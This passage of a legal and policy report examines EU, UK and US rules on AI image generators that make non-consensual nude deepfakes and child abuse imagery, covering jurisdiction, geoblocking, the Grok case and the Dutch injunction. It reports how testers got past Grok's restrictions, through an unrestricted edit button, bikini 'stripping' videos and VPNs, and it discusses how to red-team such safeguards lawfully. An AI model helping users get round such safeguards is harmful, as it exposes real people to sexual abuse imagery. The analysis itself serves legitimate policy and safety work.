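Which authority enforces the rules depends on who built the system and which platform people use it on. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is solely responsible for enforcement when the same company or corporate group makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, such as an image tool that OpenAI builds on its own model. The Commission also has the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as Grok on X. National authorities are responsible in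 most other cases, including a small app built on another company's model.

For AI inside a very large platform, the Commission starts with the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires. The AI Office can still investigate a breach afterwards. Authorities that fine a company under one law must consider final penalties for the same conduct under another. The bans do not prevent criminal prosecution or claims by the people depicted, although a company must not be punished twice for the same offence.

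### Objections to the European ban

Critics have objected both to how the EU made the rule and to its wording. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, opposed the wider omnibus package as rushed and opaque. Most of the regulation simplifies the AI Act or postpones parts of it, so the bans were an odd addition. According to the recitals, nudification apps had created an urgent need for an explicit prohibition. That explains the speed, but it does not address EDRi's complaint about the package as a whole.

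The wording is arguably vague. The bans set no numerical thresholds for "reasonable", "adequate" or "sufficiently reduce", and they are too recent for enforcement to have clarified these terms. Recital 12 partly clarifies them by naming types of safeguard and giving examples of lawful edits, but it does not specify whether one failure in 200 hostile prompts is acceptable. A numerical threshold would have been easy to game, though, because the failure rate depends heavily on who writes the test prompts.

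The bans could also encourage over-refusal. Recital 14 defends them as proportionate limits on free expression because they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people and greater nudity or explicitness, and exclude consensual material. This is a good defence of what the law prohibits, but it is less convincing about how companies will behave. A provider can face a very large fine for failing to block a fake nude, but no fine under these rules for refusing a lawful one.

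### Britain's offences for image generators

The British Parliament chose criminal offences over administrative fines. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates one offence for nudification tools and another for generators of child sexual abuse images. Both cover programs, services and "information in electronic form", so they can apply to a website or a file of model weights. The table gives the law for England and Wales.

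| | Nudification tool | Child sexual abuse image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply | The same, and also possessing |
| Test for the tool | Whether a reasonable person would consider it made, adapted or supplied for creating fake intimate images | Whether someone made or adapted it for creating abuse images, or for making their creation easier |
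| Main defence | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | The defendant did not know, or have cause to suspect, what the tool was (not available for making or adapting) |
| Maximum sentence | 3 years | 5 years |
| In force | Since 29 June 2026 | Not by August 2026 |

Most of the Act takes effect only when a minister appoints a date. The offence for generators of abuse images still had no start date in August, although ministers brought other parts into force in November.

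The nudification offence defines the tool without reference to consent, which matters only to the defence. The defendant has to prove that defence, so a defendant whose app makes fake nudes only for willing customers needs a record of the steps taken to exclude everyone else. "All reasonable steps" sounds more demanding than the European "reasonable and adequate", and in England those steps must also cover pictures in underwear.

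A general image editor probably falls outside the offence unless a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think that the company supplied it for making intimate images. Advertising, ready-made "undress" buttons and paid adult modes would all be relevant. The outcome is less clear for a company that never advertised such a use but ignored repeated reports that its editor undresses people. Continuing to supply the editor after learning of the problem would weaken the company's defence, but a court would have to decide whether it changes what the product is "for".

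The offence for abuse-image generators targets offenders who optimise an ordinary model to produce such images, for example by training it further on abuse images or on one child's likeness. Some sell the resulting models. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The statute does not expressly exempt developers, but it has roughly the same effect because it covers only tools made or adapted for creating abuse images. A general model that fails to refuse a prompt does not meet that requirement.

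Under both offences, a director or manager who consents to or connives in the company's offence is also guilty. Since 29 June 2026, the Act has also made a company guilty of any offence a senior manager commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Senior managers include people who play a significant role in decisions about a substantial part of the business, which could cover the head of an image product who approves an adult mode.

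### Rules for chatbots in Britain

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, but it was not written for chatbots. *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing from October, still described it as applying to search services and to services where users share content with each other. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026), a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornographic content.

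The same picture can therefore fall under different rules depending on where it appears. If a user posts an AI-generated image on a social network, the Act treats it like any other post, according to *AI chatbots and online regulation* by Ofcom, the online safety regulator. The Act may not apply if a standalone chatbot shows the same image to one user. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) reports that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's nudification function.

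The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers close this gap through regulations. These can extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to any internet service that can generate AI content, even if generation is only a small part of the service. The regulations could require risk assessments, reports of child abuse material and measures against users who commit serious offences with the tool. Stephenson Harwood puts the maximum penalty for breaching the Online Safety Act at 10% of global revenue. Ministers have until 31 December 2026 to report their progress to Parliament, unless they present draft regulations before then.

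Chatbots inside social networks already face more pressure. On 16 November the minister responsible for online safety presented revised codes of practice to Parliament. The codes recommend that services ban users who "generate, share or upload" child sexual exploitation and abuse content (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). They also recommend technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images, which is particularly relevant to newly generated images because they cannot be in a database of known ones.

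### When testing a safeguard is a crime

The obvious way to test whether an image generator will produce child abuse material is to request it, but if the safeguards fail, the tester has made an illegal image. In English law, making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child is an offence even if the tester works for the developer and wanted the request to fail. Saving the image as evidence may add a possession offence. Tests for fake nudes of real adults raise a similar problem unless the people depicted have agreed.

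The UK Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that companies were either legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk. As a result, they could not identify when safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked. This undermines any law that requires effective safeguards, because a company may be unable to produce the best evidence that its safeguards work without breaking another law.

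In response, the 2026 Act provides for a "technology testing defence". Ministers can make regulations to protect authorised people who investigate whether someone built a tool to make prohibited material or test whether a tool could be used to make it. The original bill covered only generators of child abuse images. The government later widened the power to include extreme pornography and intimate images of adults, so one authorisation could cover most of what a developer needs to test.

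The power took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only after Parliament approves regulations and a minister authorises that tester. A developer who begins testing before then does not have this defence, even with good intentions and careful records. The regulations can attach conditions and fees, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The UK Government cited the pace of technical change and the sensitivity of the material to justify this flexibility.

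The list of offences for which the regulations can provide a defence includes making indecent images of children, creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults, and possessing a generator of abuse images. It omits the nudification-tool offence and two of the new pornography offences, which cover sex between relatives and adults who pretend to be under 16. The first omission matters mainly to testers who adapt a model to see how easily someone could turn it into a nudification tool, because possessing such a tool is not a crime. Ministers can add offences to the list later.

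In European law, by contrast, recital 13 states that the ban on systems for child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses) where national law provides a defence for people who have a right to handle the material. A provider in a country without a suitable defence must still have safeguards that "demonstrably" work. But recital 15 leaves national criminal law in place, so successfully attacking those safeguards in a test could be a crime.

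Developers can still collect some evidence without making prohibited pictures. They can send requests to the language model or prompt filter without running the image generator, and count the refusals. They can also test the image filter with lawful adult material, or have an authorised organisation run a classifier on known abuse images and report only the scores. None of these methods fully shows how the layers work together, because a request that passes the prompt filter might still fail at the generator or the output classifier. These methods are probably the best available to a developer without authorisation, and a regulator who asks for proof should take that into account.

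### State laws in the United States

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to publishers and platforms, so American rules on the tools themselves come mainly from the states. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This covers a dedicated nudification app but is unlikely to cover a general chatbot, because its developer can point to other purposes. The Texas act also bans intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child, even if the system has other purposes.

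The Texas attorney general enforces the Act and must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Civil penalties run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, depending partly on whether the company can correct it, with daily penalties for violations that continue. The Act offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through their own testing, including red-teaming. This gives developers a reason to test, but state law cannot protect them from federal child pornography law. The federal defence for possession covers people who have fewer than three images and promptly destroy or report them, so it is of little use in a systematic test.

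A separate Texas law, House Bill 581 of 2025, comes closer to regulating consent directly. It applies to websites that offer the public a tool for making sexual material that is harmful to minors. These websites must verify that their users are adults and ensure that anyone whose face and body are used as a source is an adult who has consented. The age check has some support from *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the US Supreme Court upheld an earlier Texas age-check requirement for pornography websites. That case did not concern AI tools or the consent of people depicted.

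California's Assembly Bill 621, also from 2025, allows people depicted in sexual deepfakes to sue those who knowingly help to make or distribute them, and allows public prosecutors to seek civil penalties. It presumes that a supplier that keeps a deepfake pornography service running is knowingly helping if it continues to do so more than 30 days after receiving evidence of what the service does. A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface could be one of those suppliers, so it needs a way to receive such evidence and cut off the customer.

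Constitutional challenges are most likely to succeed against rules that cover text or invented people. *Ashcroft* protects much virtual material that is not obscene, and the Texas ban on chatbots that imitate children applies to text alone. A state has a stronger case when it protects a real person from a realistic fake, because that person suffers an identifiable injury.

### What these laws require of a refusal policy

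| Law | What the developer or operator has to do |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reliably prevent realistic intimate material of identifiable people without consent, and child sexual abuse material; keep evidence that the safeguards work; correct reported failures |
| UK nudification offence | If the tool is for making intimate images, take all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual ones, including pictures in underwear |
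| UK offence for abuse-image generators | Do not make, adapt, keep or supply a tool built for that purpose; no specific refusal duty for general models |
| UK Online Safety Act | Reduce illegal content on platforms and search services; ministers can extend the duties to other AI services |
| Texas governance act | Do not build a tool solely for unlawful sexual images, or a chatbot that imitates a child in sexual conversations |
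| Texas House Bill 581 | Check that users are adults, and that the people depicted are adults who agreed |
| California Assembly Bill 621 | Do not knowingly help to make or distribute sexual deepfakes; stop supplying services that do |

The EU AI Act is the most demanding of these laws for a general image generator, because it applies even if the provider never intended any sexual use. It clearly requires safeguards against two of the six test requests, the private nude and the composite. A provider that reliably blocks both has addressed most of what the European bans cover, which would also help it prove in Britain that it took reasonable steps.

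The European bans require a provider to refuse the swimwear picture only if it reveals intimate parts, and they do not cover the invented adult or the written story. In Britain, a service that sells edits of real people in their underwear needs controls on consent, even if it never shows anyone naked. A Texas website built to produce explicit nudes of invented adults may do so, but it must check the user's age first.

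## Whose law applies across borders, and what blocking by country achieves

A single image request can involve several countries. Suppose a man in Dublin uploads a photograph of a woman in Seoul, and a Californian company's image generator turns it into a nude. The main Irish offences depend on distribution, so he may commit no crime in Ireland if he keeps the picture to himself, but making it is a crime under South Korean law. The company needs to know whether Korean law applies to a request that nobody in Korea made, and what Korea could do if the company ignored that law.

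### Four grounds for authority

Countries most readily claim authority over what people do on their territory, so the user's location usually matters most. A user who generates a sexual deepfake in London can be prosecuted there even if the company and its servers are abroad.

States can also claim jurisdiction through a connection with the victim. Under Article 6 of South Korea's Criminal Act, Korean courts can try a foreigner for a crime committed abroad against a Korean national, unless the act was lawful where it took place. The man in Dublin is therefore probably safe from a Korean prosecution as long as he shows nobody the picture. A Korean citizen who did the same in Dublin could be prosecuted, because Article 3 applies the Act to Koreans everywhere. Civil law can be more favourable to victims. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets people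 sue a company in the member state where they live.

A company's home country has the most practical power over it, since its managers, staff and bank accounts are usually there. Regulators in other countries tend to ask whether the service targets their country. Access alone is a weak reason to regulate a website, since almost any site is accessible almost everywhere, so they look for local advertising, a local language or many local users. Ofcom, the British regulator, used this kind of evidence against 4chan, an American message board. It pointed out that over 7% of 4chan's users were British and that the site promoted this figure to potential advertisers, according to the court ruling excerpted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

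The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that put an AI system on the European market and foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the EU. The second rule might apply to a picture generated in America and circulated in France, but it is uncertain how far the rule extends.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a country's power to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to enforce one (enforcement jurisdiction). The British Parliament can pass a law that applies to a company in Texas, but British officials would need an American court's help to seize the company's bank account there.

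A state that gets no help abroad can still seize a company's local assets, order internet providers to block its service, or stop local advertisers and payment companies from dealing with it. A country's laws therefore put much more pressure on a company with offices and customers there than on one with neither. X, for example, serves Europe through an Irish subsidiary, X Internet Unlimited Company, so European authorities have a local company to act against.

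### The French order against Yahoo

In 2000, a French anti-racism group and a French Jewish student group sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. Displaying such objects is an offence in France. Yahoo replied that the site served Americans, that the US Constitution protected the listings, and that it could not keep French users out. The court held that the harm occurred in France. It also noted that Yahoo showed French visitors advertisements in French, which weakened its claim that the site was for Americans.

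The judge asked three experts whether Yahoo could block French users. They estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. In November 2000 the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day. The court therefore accepted a block that it knew would miss some French users, and it left Americans free to see the auctions.

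Yahoo banned most of these items from its auctions soon afterwards, but also asked a federal court in California to declare the French order unenforceable. A district judge did so in 2001, ruling that enforcing the order would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2006 an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ordered the case dismissed. Three judges thought American courts had no jurisdiction over the French groups, and three others thought the dispute was premature, partly because the groups had never tried to collect the money. The panel therefore never settled whether an American court would have to enforce such an order.

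### Worldwide orders in Europe and Australia

The Yahoo order concerned access from France. Later cases asked whether a court can make a company remove something for everyone.

*Google v. CNIL* (2019) concerned an order by the French data protection authority, the CNIL, that Google remove certain search results about individuals from every version of its search engine. Google removed them from its European versions and offered to hide them from people searching from the individual's own country. The CNIL found this inadequate and fined Google €100,000. The Court of Justice of the EU held that EU law did not require worldwide removal, since many countries have no right to have such results removed or balance privacy and access to information differently. Google did have to remove the results throughout the EU and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, Europeans from finding them through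 a foreign version. The Court added that national authorities could still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved, because EU law did not forbid it.

Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook*. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, had won an injunction over a post that insulted her, and Facebook had blocked the post only in Austria. The court held that the EU's e-commerce directive put no territorial limit on such injunctions, so an Austrian court could order Facebook to remove the post worldwide, along with others with essentially the same content, if the order respected international law. Geoblocking is often enough under EU law, but a company cannot assume that a court will accept it.

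The Federal Court of Australia was more cautious in 2024. After an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, the eSafety Commissioner told X to remove 65 posts containing the video. X hid them only from users in Australia. The Commissioner argued that this was not enough because Australians could still watch the video through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The Online Safety Act required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material.

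Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend a temporary order that had required X to hide the posts from everyone. He did not read "reasonable" as letting an Australian official decide what people worldwide may see, because other countries would regard that as interference in their affairs. An American court was also unlikely to enforce such an order. The Commissioner dropped the case the following month.

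These decisions limit what a court can force a company to do, but they do not prevent the company from adopting a worldwide rule voluntarily. Justice Kennett's concern about foreign audiences also applies less to sexual deepfakes, because people abroad have a real interest in seeing footage of a newsworthy attack but very little interest in obtaining a fake nude of a stranger.

### Ofcom and 4chan

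Britain's Online Safety Act protects people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see, as Ofcom (2026) stated when it opened its investigation into X in January 2026. A foreign site can therefore comply by blocking users in the UK.

4chan refused to change its service for British users or to block them. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties* (2025) records a £20,000 fine in October 2025 for failing to provide information. In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, including £450,000 for not checking the ages of users who could see pornography. Daily penalties for continued non-compliance could add about £48,000 to the March fines.

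4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as a British government body, is immune from such suits. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violate the First Amendment or whether an American court would enforce the fines (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). The forums could raise both points if Ofcom tried to collect the fines in the United States.

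The judge did indicate how such an attempt might go, noting that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Byrne (2026), 4chan's lawyer, quotes these remarks in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* and argues that the dispute is effectively over. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee on 20 October that if foreign courts get in the way, Ofcom will at some point have to accept that it cannot recover the money. Byrne treats this as a concession, but the remark was conditional, and Ofcom has not withdrawn the fines. Still, Byrne is probably right that Ofcom will not collect from a company whose assets are all in America.

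Most other fined sites have not paid either. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee, reports 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million. Only two providers had paid, a total of £135,000. Most of the targets so far have been small foreign services, and Griffiths expects larger companies to pay more readily because they usually have assets in Britain.

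Four of the sites that Ofcom fined have blocked British users and three operate as before, according to an account of Dawes's evidence quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Once a site blocks British users, it is no longer breaking the Act, so Ofcom can no longer ask a court to order internet providers to block it. The site could restore access the next day, so Griffiths suggests allowing pre-emptive orders.

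Two bills before the U.S. Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that target them. If either passes, a foreign regulator that issues an order against an American could face the kind of lawsuit that Judge Contreras dismissed.

A large AI company cannot easily copy 4chan's strategy because it has foreign staff, subscribers and business customers, and often foreign subsidiaries. The constitutional argument would also be weaker for sexual deepfakes, since publishing one is a federal crime in the United States too.

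### How many images Grok produced

The Grok episode tested many of these powers at once. On or around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the platform with Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly.

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit. It took a random sample of 20,000 pictures from the about 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help classify them. It judged 12,995 to be sexualised, of which 101 appeared to show children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, including 23,338 that appear to show children.

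The total of 3 million is not a count of crimes or victims, because CCDH's category included swimwear and underwear and the researchers did not examine the prompts. Some pictures may have shown invented people, people who had agreed, or people who wore just as little in the original. The estimate for children rests on 101 pictures, and sampling error alone gives a plausible range of about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes at least 23,000 pictures as child sexual abuse material, but a sexualised picture of someone who appears under age does not meet every country's definition of that term.

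AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, separately analysed more than 20,000 Grok images. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", most of them women, and 2% appeared to be minors, according to AFP's *Pressure piles on Musk's X to curb sexualised deepfakes* (2026). The two organisations used different categories, so their figures for minors are not directly comparable. Both found that more than half of Grok's output was revealing pictures, which is hard to attribute to a few determined abusers.

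Governments responded within two weeks. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so the next day. The Philippines announced a block on 15 January, even though X had announced new restrictions the day before. Malaysia's communications minister said X's measures were incomplete and promised to restore access once X could prevent Grok from generating the images. All three countries had restored access by early February. While the blocks lasted, they kept people in those countries from using Grok, but a user in Australia could still use it to undress a Malaysian woman in a photo.

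### The two parts of X's response

X first limited Grok's image generation to paying users, on about 9 January. On 14 January it announced two further restrictions, which news reports often merged. The opening of the report by AP (2026) tells readers that Grok would stop editing photos of real people into revealing clothing in places where that is illegal. The statement quoted by DW was different:

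| | Editing photographs | Generating images |
|---|---|---|
| What X restricted | Putting real people into revealing clothing, such as bikinis | Showing real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing |
| Where | No geographical limit | Only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" |
| Part of the service named | The Grok account on X | The Grok account and Grok in X |

Neither part mentioned Grok's own website or its separate app. X's statement also did not list the countries where it considered such images illegal.

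The geographical distinction may have lasted less than a week. In a letter of 6 March, quoted in Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), lawyers for xAI and X said that safeguards against generating real people in revealing clothing had applied "globally" since at least 20 January. If so, the companies had replaced their local rule with a worldwide one, though the lawyers did not explain why in the letter.

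### Tests of the restrictions

Several tests found gaps. The Washington Times (2026) reported on 15 January that non-subscribers could still change pictures through an "edit image" button, although X had said only subscribers could. The Guardian reported the next day that it had made short videos in which real, fully clothed women stripped to bikinis, and had posted such material on X with no sign of moderation.

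On 9 March, Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing. Grok generated the video without requiring confirmation that he had consented. The same day, the companies' lawyers were still defending the safeguards and asking Offlimits for the exact prompts and account details to investigate. Offlimits told them both free and paid accounts could still generate illegal images.

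These tests show that people could get around the restrictions, but not how often the restrictions worked, because someone who tries many prompts and reports one success provides no failure rate. The Dutch test is still damaging for xAI because the Netherlands punishes making sexual deepfakes, so either a worldwide safeguard or an effective local one should have stopped the video.

### The Dutch injunction

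On 26 March the Amsterdam court ruled for Offlimits. The companies agreed that Grok should not make such material but argued they had already done enough. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI also argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did. The judge found it inconsistent to claim both that Grok could not generate child abuse images and that no safeguard could be fully reliable.

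The court applied the GDPR to pictures of real people, because a photograph of someone's face is personal data. The GDPR also gave it jurisdiction over foreign companies, since the people it was protecting lived in the Netherlands. An invented child has no personal data, so the court treated abuse images without a real child as a wrong under Dutch civil law. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that relying on Dutch civil law limited the order against X's American company, because the court had no jurisdiction over harm outside the Netherlands from images of fictitious people.

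The court also rejected the argument that only the users who typed the prompts were responsible. xAI designed and controlled the image generator, so it was the right party to prevent unlawful results. The order carries a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, and requires X to stop offering Grok on its platform while the violations continue.

Commentators disagree about how far the order extends. DutchNews.nl (2026) described it as covering only images of Dutch residents spread in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argued that the order bars Grok from offering the undressing function anywhere, because Grok does not check where victims live.

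The summary in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) suggests that DutchNews.nl merged two separate bans. One protects residents of the Netherlands from non-consensual undressing, and the other covers making, distributing or possessing child abuse material in the Netherlands. The undressing ban therefore depends on where the victim lives, and the summary does not limit it to users in the Netherlands.

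Offlimits' reading is therefore persuasive in practice, even though the court did not order protection for everyone in the world. xAI could in theory comply by refusing only pictures of Dutch residents, but a photograph rarely shows where the person lives. The only reliable way to protect Dutch residents is to refuse to undress anyone without proof of consent. This gives the order a worldwide effect without making it the kind of worldwide order that the Australian court refused to give. The Dutch ruling is one court's interim decision, so a fuller trial or an appeal could still change it.

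### Investigations and lawsuits elsewhere

Other proceedings have moved more slowly. The table gives the latest reported step in each.

| Authority or claimant | Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | X's duties under the Online Safety Act | Opened 12 January 2026; narrowed in October; no provisional finding by then |
| European Commission | X's risk assessments and safeguards under the Digital Services Act | Opened 26 January 2026; no outcome by 3 December |
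| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Compliance with the GDPR | Opened in February 2026 |
| California's attorney general | Whether xAI broke state law | Announced on 14 January 2026 |
| Three Tennessee teenagers; the city of Baltimore | Civil claims in the United States | Filed in March 2026 |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains why Ofcom narrowed the British case. Ofcom found that some accounts could reach age-restricted pornography on X without proving that their users were adults. X fixed this problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports, and Ofcom set aside the part of the investigation about protecting children from harmful content. Ofcom is still examining whether X protected British users from illegal content. The case covers X, not the standalone Grok chatbot.

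The European investigation raises a similar question about whether Grok counts as part of X. Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act must cover both the platform and related systems. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was part of X's service or at least a related system, and asks whether Europe needed the new AI Act bans or just better enforcement of existing law. That criticism seems fair for Grok on X, but the Digital Services Act would not have helped much against a small nudification app with no large platform behind it.

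The Amsterdam court issued its order about five weeks after Offlimits filed its claim. Offlimits only had to show that the safeguards were doubtful enough to justify urgent action, whereas a regulator must build a case that can support a large fine. Developers should therefore expect private claimants to get the first binding orders in at least some countries.

### When the victim lives in another country

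Just Security describes X's geoblocking as "obviously inadequate" because it depends on where the user is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture. A user in a country without a ban can generate a fake of a woman in Britain and send it to people she knows within minutes, so the block doesn't protect her even when it works as designed. Users can also get around it with a VPN.

When Facebook hid the insulting post in Austria, it protected the politician's reputation among the people most likely to know her. Hiding a post in the victim's country can therefore reduce the harm even if the post remains visible elsewhere. Blocking image generation in her country, however, stops only the users who are there. Someone abroad can still make the file and share it through services that the image generator's operator doesn't control.

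But geoblocking can prevent some abuse. Many offenders target classmates, colleagues and former partners, who usually live in the same country, as in the South Korean school and university cases. A block in South Korea would stop some of these offenders, especially teenagers acting on impulse. Geoblocking protects celebrities much less well, because the people who target them may live anywhere, and it does little for someone whose abusive former partner has moved abroad.

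A developer could instead apply the law of the victim's country, but would need to know who she is and where she lives. Collecting that information about everyone in uploaded photographs would create a serious privacy problem. For the private nude and the composite, refusing in every country is simpler and protects more people.

The invented adult, the drawing and the story about adults have no real victim whose home country could matter, so which law applies depends mainly on where the user is, where the company operates and whether it targets a particular market. Blocking by the user's country suits these requests much better than those that involve a real victim, although some users will still get around the block.

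## Building country-specific rules into a hosted model

To apply a local rule to a request with no real victim, such as one for a realistic nude of an invented adult, the operator of a hosted model has to estimate where the user is, decide which countries' laws might apply, look up those laws and work out whether they cover the request. It can then answer, refuse or explain. If each of the four steps before the response were right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, the system would get all four right for only about 81% of requests.

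### Where the user is

| Signal | Why it helps | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Comes with every request | A VPN, a company network or a roaming phone can make the user appear to be elsewhere |
| Billing country | Harder to fake | Shows where the card comes from; free users have none |
| Operator's setting | A business that builds on the model usually knows its market | One setting covers every customer, including foreign visitors |
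| User's statement | Can settle a conflict between other signals | Someone who knows the rule has a reason to lie |
| Language | Present in every written prompt | Many countries share a language, and people take theirs abroad |

A British tourist in Seoul may pay with a British card, write in English and use a phone that keeps a British network address while roaming. Every automatic signal points to Britain, although Korean law applies. VPN users create the same error on purpose. An operator can recognise many commercial VPN addresses, but it still won't know where the user is. US state laws make the problem harder because the operator must also know the user's state.

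Language is the weakest of these signals, but a model may rely on it when no better signal is available. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of multilingual chatbots, found that the language of a question influences which jurisdiction a model assumes, and that the model can assume the wrong one and still give a fluent, plausible answer. A Korean speaker in Los Angeles could therefore get Korean rules, and an English speaker in Singapore could get American ones.

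*WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer information-seeking questions, treats the country as unknown unless the question contains an explicit cue, such as a named state or a national tax form. Its scoring guide marks down answers that default to American law without saying so. A refusal policy could sensibly adopt the same convention and treat language as weak evidence of the country at most.

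### Which law applies and what it says

Which law applies can depend on the user's location, the user's nationality and the victim's home country, and the system has no data on the last two. The global floor should therefore cover requests that sexualise a real person. For other requests, the operator needs the rules of each country where the user might plausibly be and each country where the company does business.

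The operator could ask the model what those rules are, but models have a poor record on this. Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *SafeWorld*, tested eleven language models on 2,342 questions about the customs and laws of 50 countries. An automated web search could confirm only 61.7% of the norms and laws that GPT-4-turbo cited. For GPT-4o, the figure was 56.1% for questions about Western countries and 42.2% for questions about others. Two models designed to work with web search did no better than the rest. *Place Matters* (2025), which tests models for invented law in answers about Los Angeles, London and Sydney, suggests that the differences would be larger for places whose languages have fewer digital resources.

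An operator does not need to rely on a model's training for legal knowledge, though newer models surely contain more of it. Lawyers can write each country's rule in advance as a short record that software retrieves. The record should include what the rule covers, its exceptions, the date it takes effect and the date someone last checked it.

### Classifying the request by legal element

The question of whether a picture is illegal in South Korea combines several smaller questions that the system could answer separately: whether the picture shows a real person, whether it is realistic, whether it shows genitals or only underwear, whether the figure looks adult, and whether the user uploaded a photograph. The answers are mostly the same in every country, but each country's rule combines them differently. The EU bans on AI systems apply only when a picture is realistic and shows an identifiable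 person's intimate parts. English law also covers underwear, and the Korean bill on fictional people would remove the need for a real person. When a law changes, the operator can often change how the answers are combined without changing the classifier.

Some legal terms, such as "sexual desire or shame" in South Korea's Article 14-2, are harder to break down. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that a model asked about a disputed legal term tends to pick one reading and present it as fact, which hides the alternatives. The operator should therefore choose its own reading and write it down, for example that a swimwear edit is covered if the pose is sexual. Lawyers can then criticise that choice, and the system will at least have the same instruction every time.

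### Telling the user why

When the system refuses because of a local law, it can say so or give a generic refusal. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that consumer products such as ChatGPT will tell users when a response omits something for legal reasons, what type of information is missing and why. With that information, travellers can object if the system has placed them in the wrong country, and users can tell a legal restriction from the company's own preference.

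Telling users that a picture is unavailable "in your country" may lead some of them to turn on a VPN. But the laws are public, so hiding the reason would do little to prevent this. The explanation should come from the stored rule, because models' own accounts of why they refused are unreliable.

### Rules in the system prompt

The easiest way to apply a local rule is to add it and the user's estimated country to the system prompt. This takes minutes and requires no model training, but models do not follow such instructions reliably.

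Yin and colleagues tested whether models chose the right type of response: pointing out a specific violation, covering several countries' rules, declining to answer, or simply answering. GPT-4-turbo chose correctly 28.5% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options. Telling it in the system prompt to consider regional differences did not help (27.7%), and supplying the correct norm or law for the question raised the figure only to 33.2%. The model's main problem was therefore applying the rule, which better legal research alone would not have fixed.

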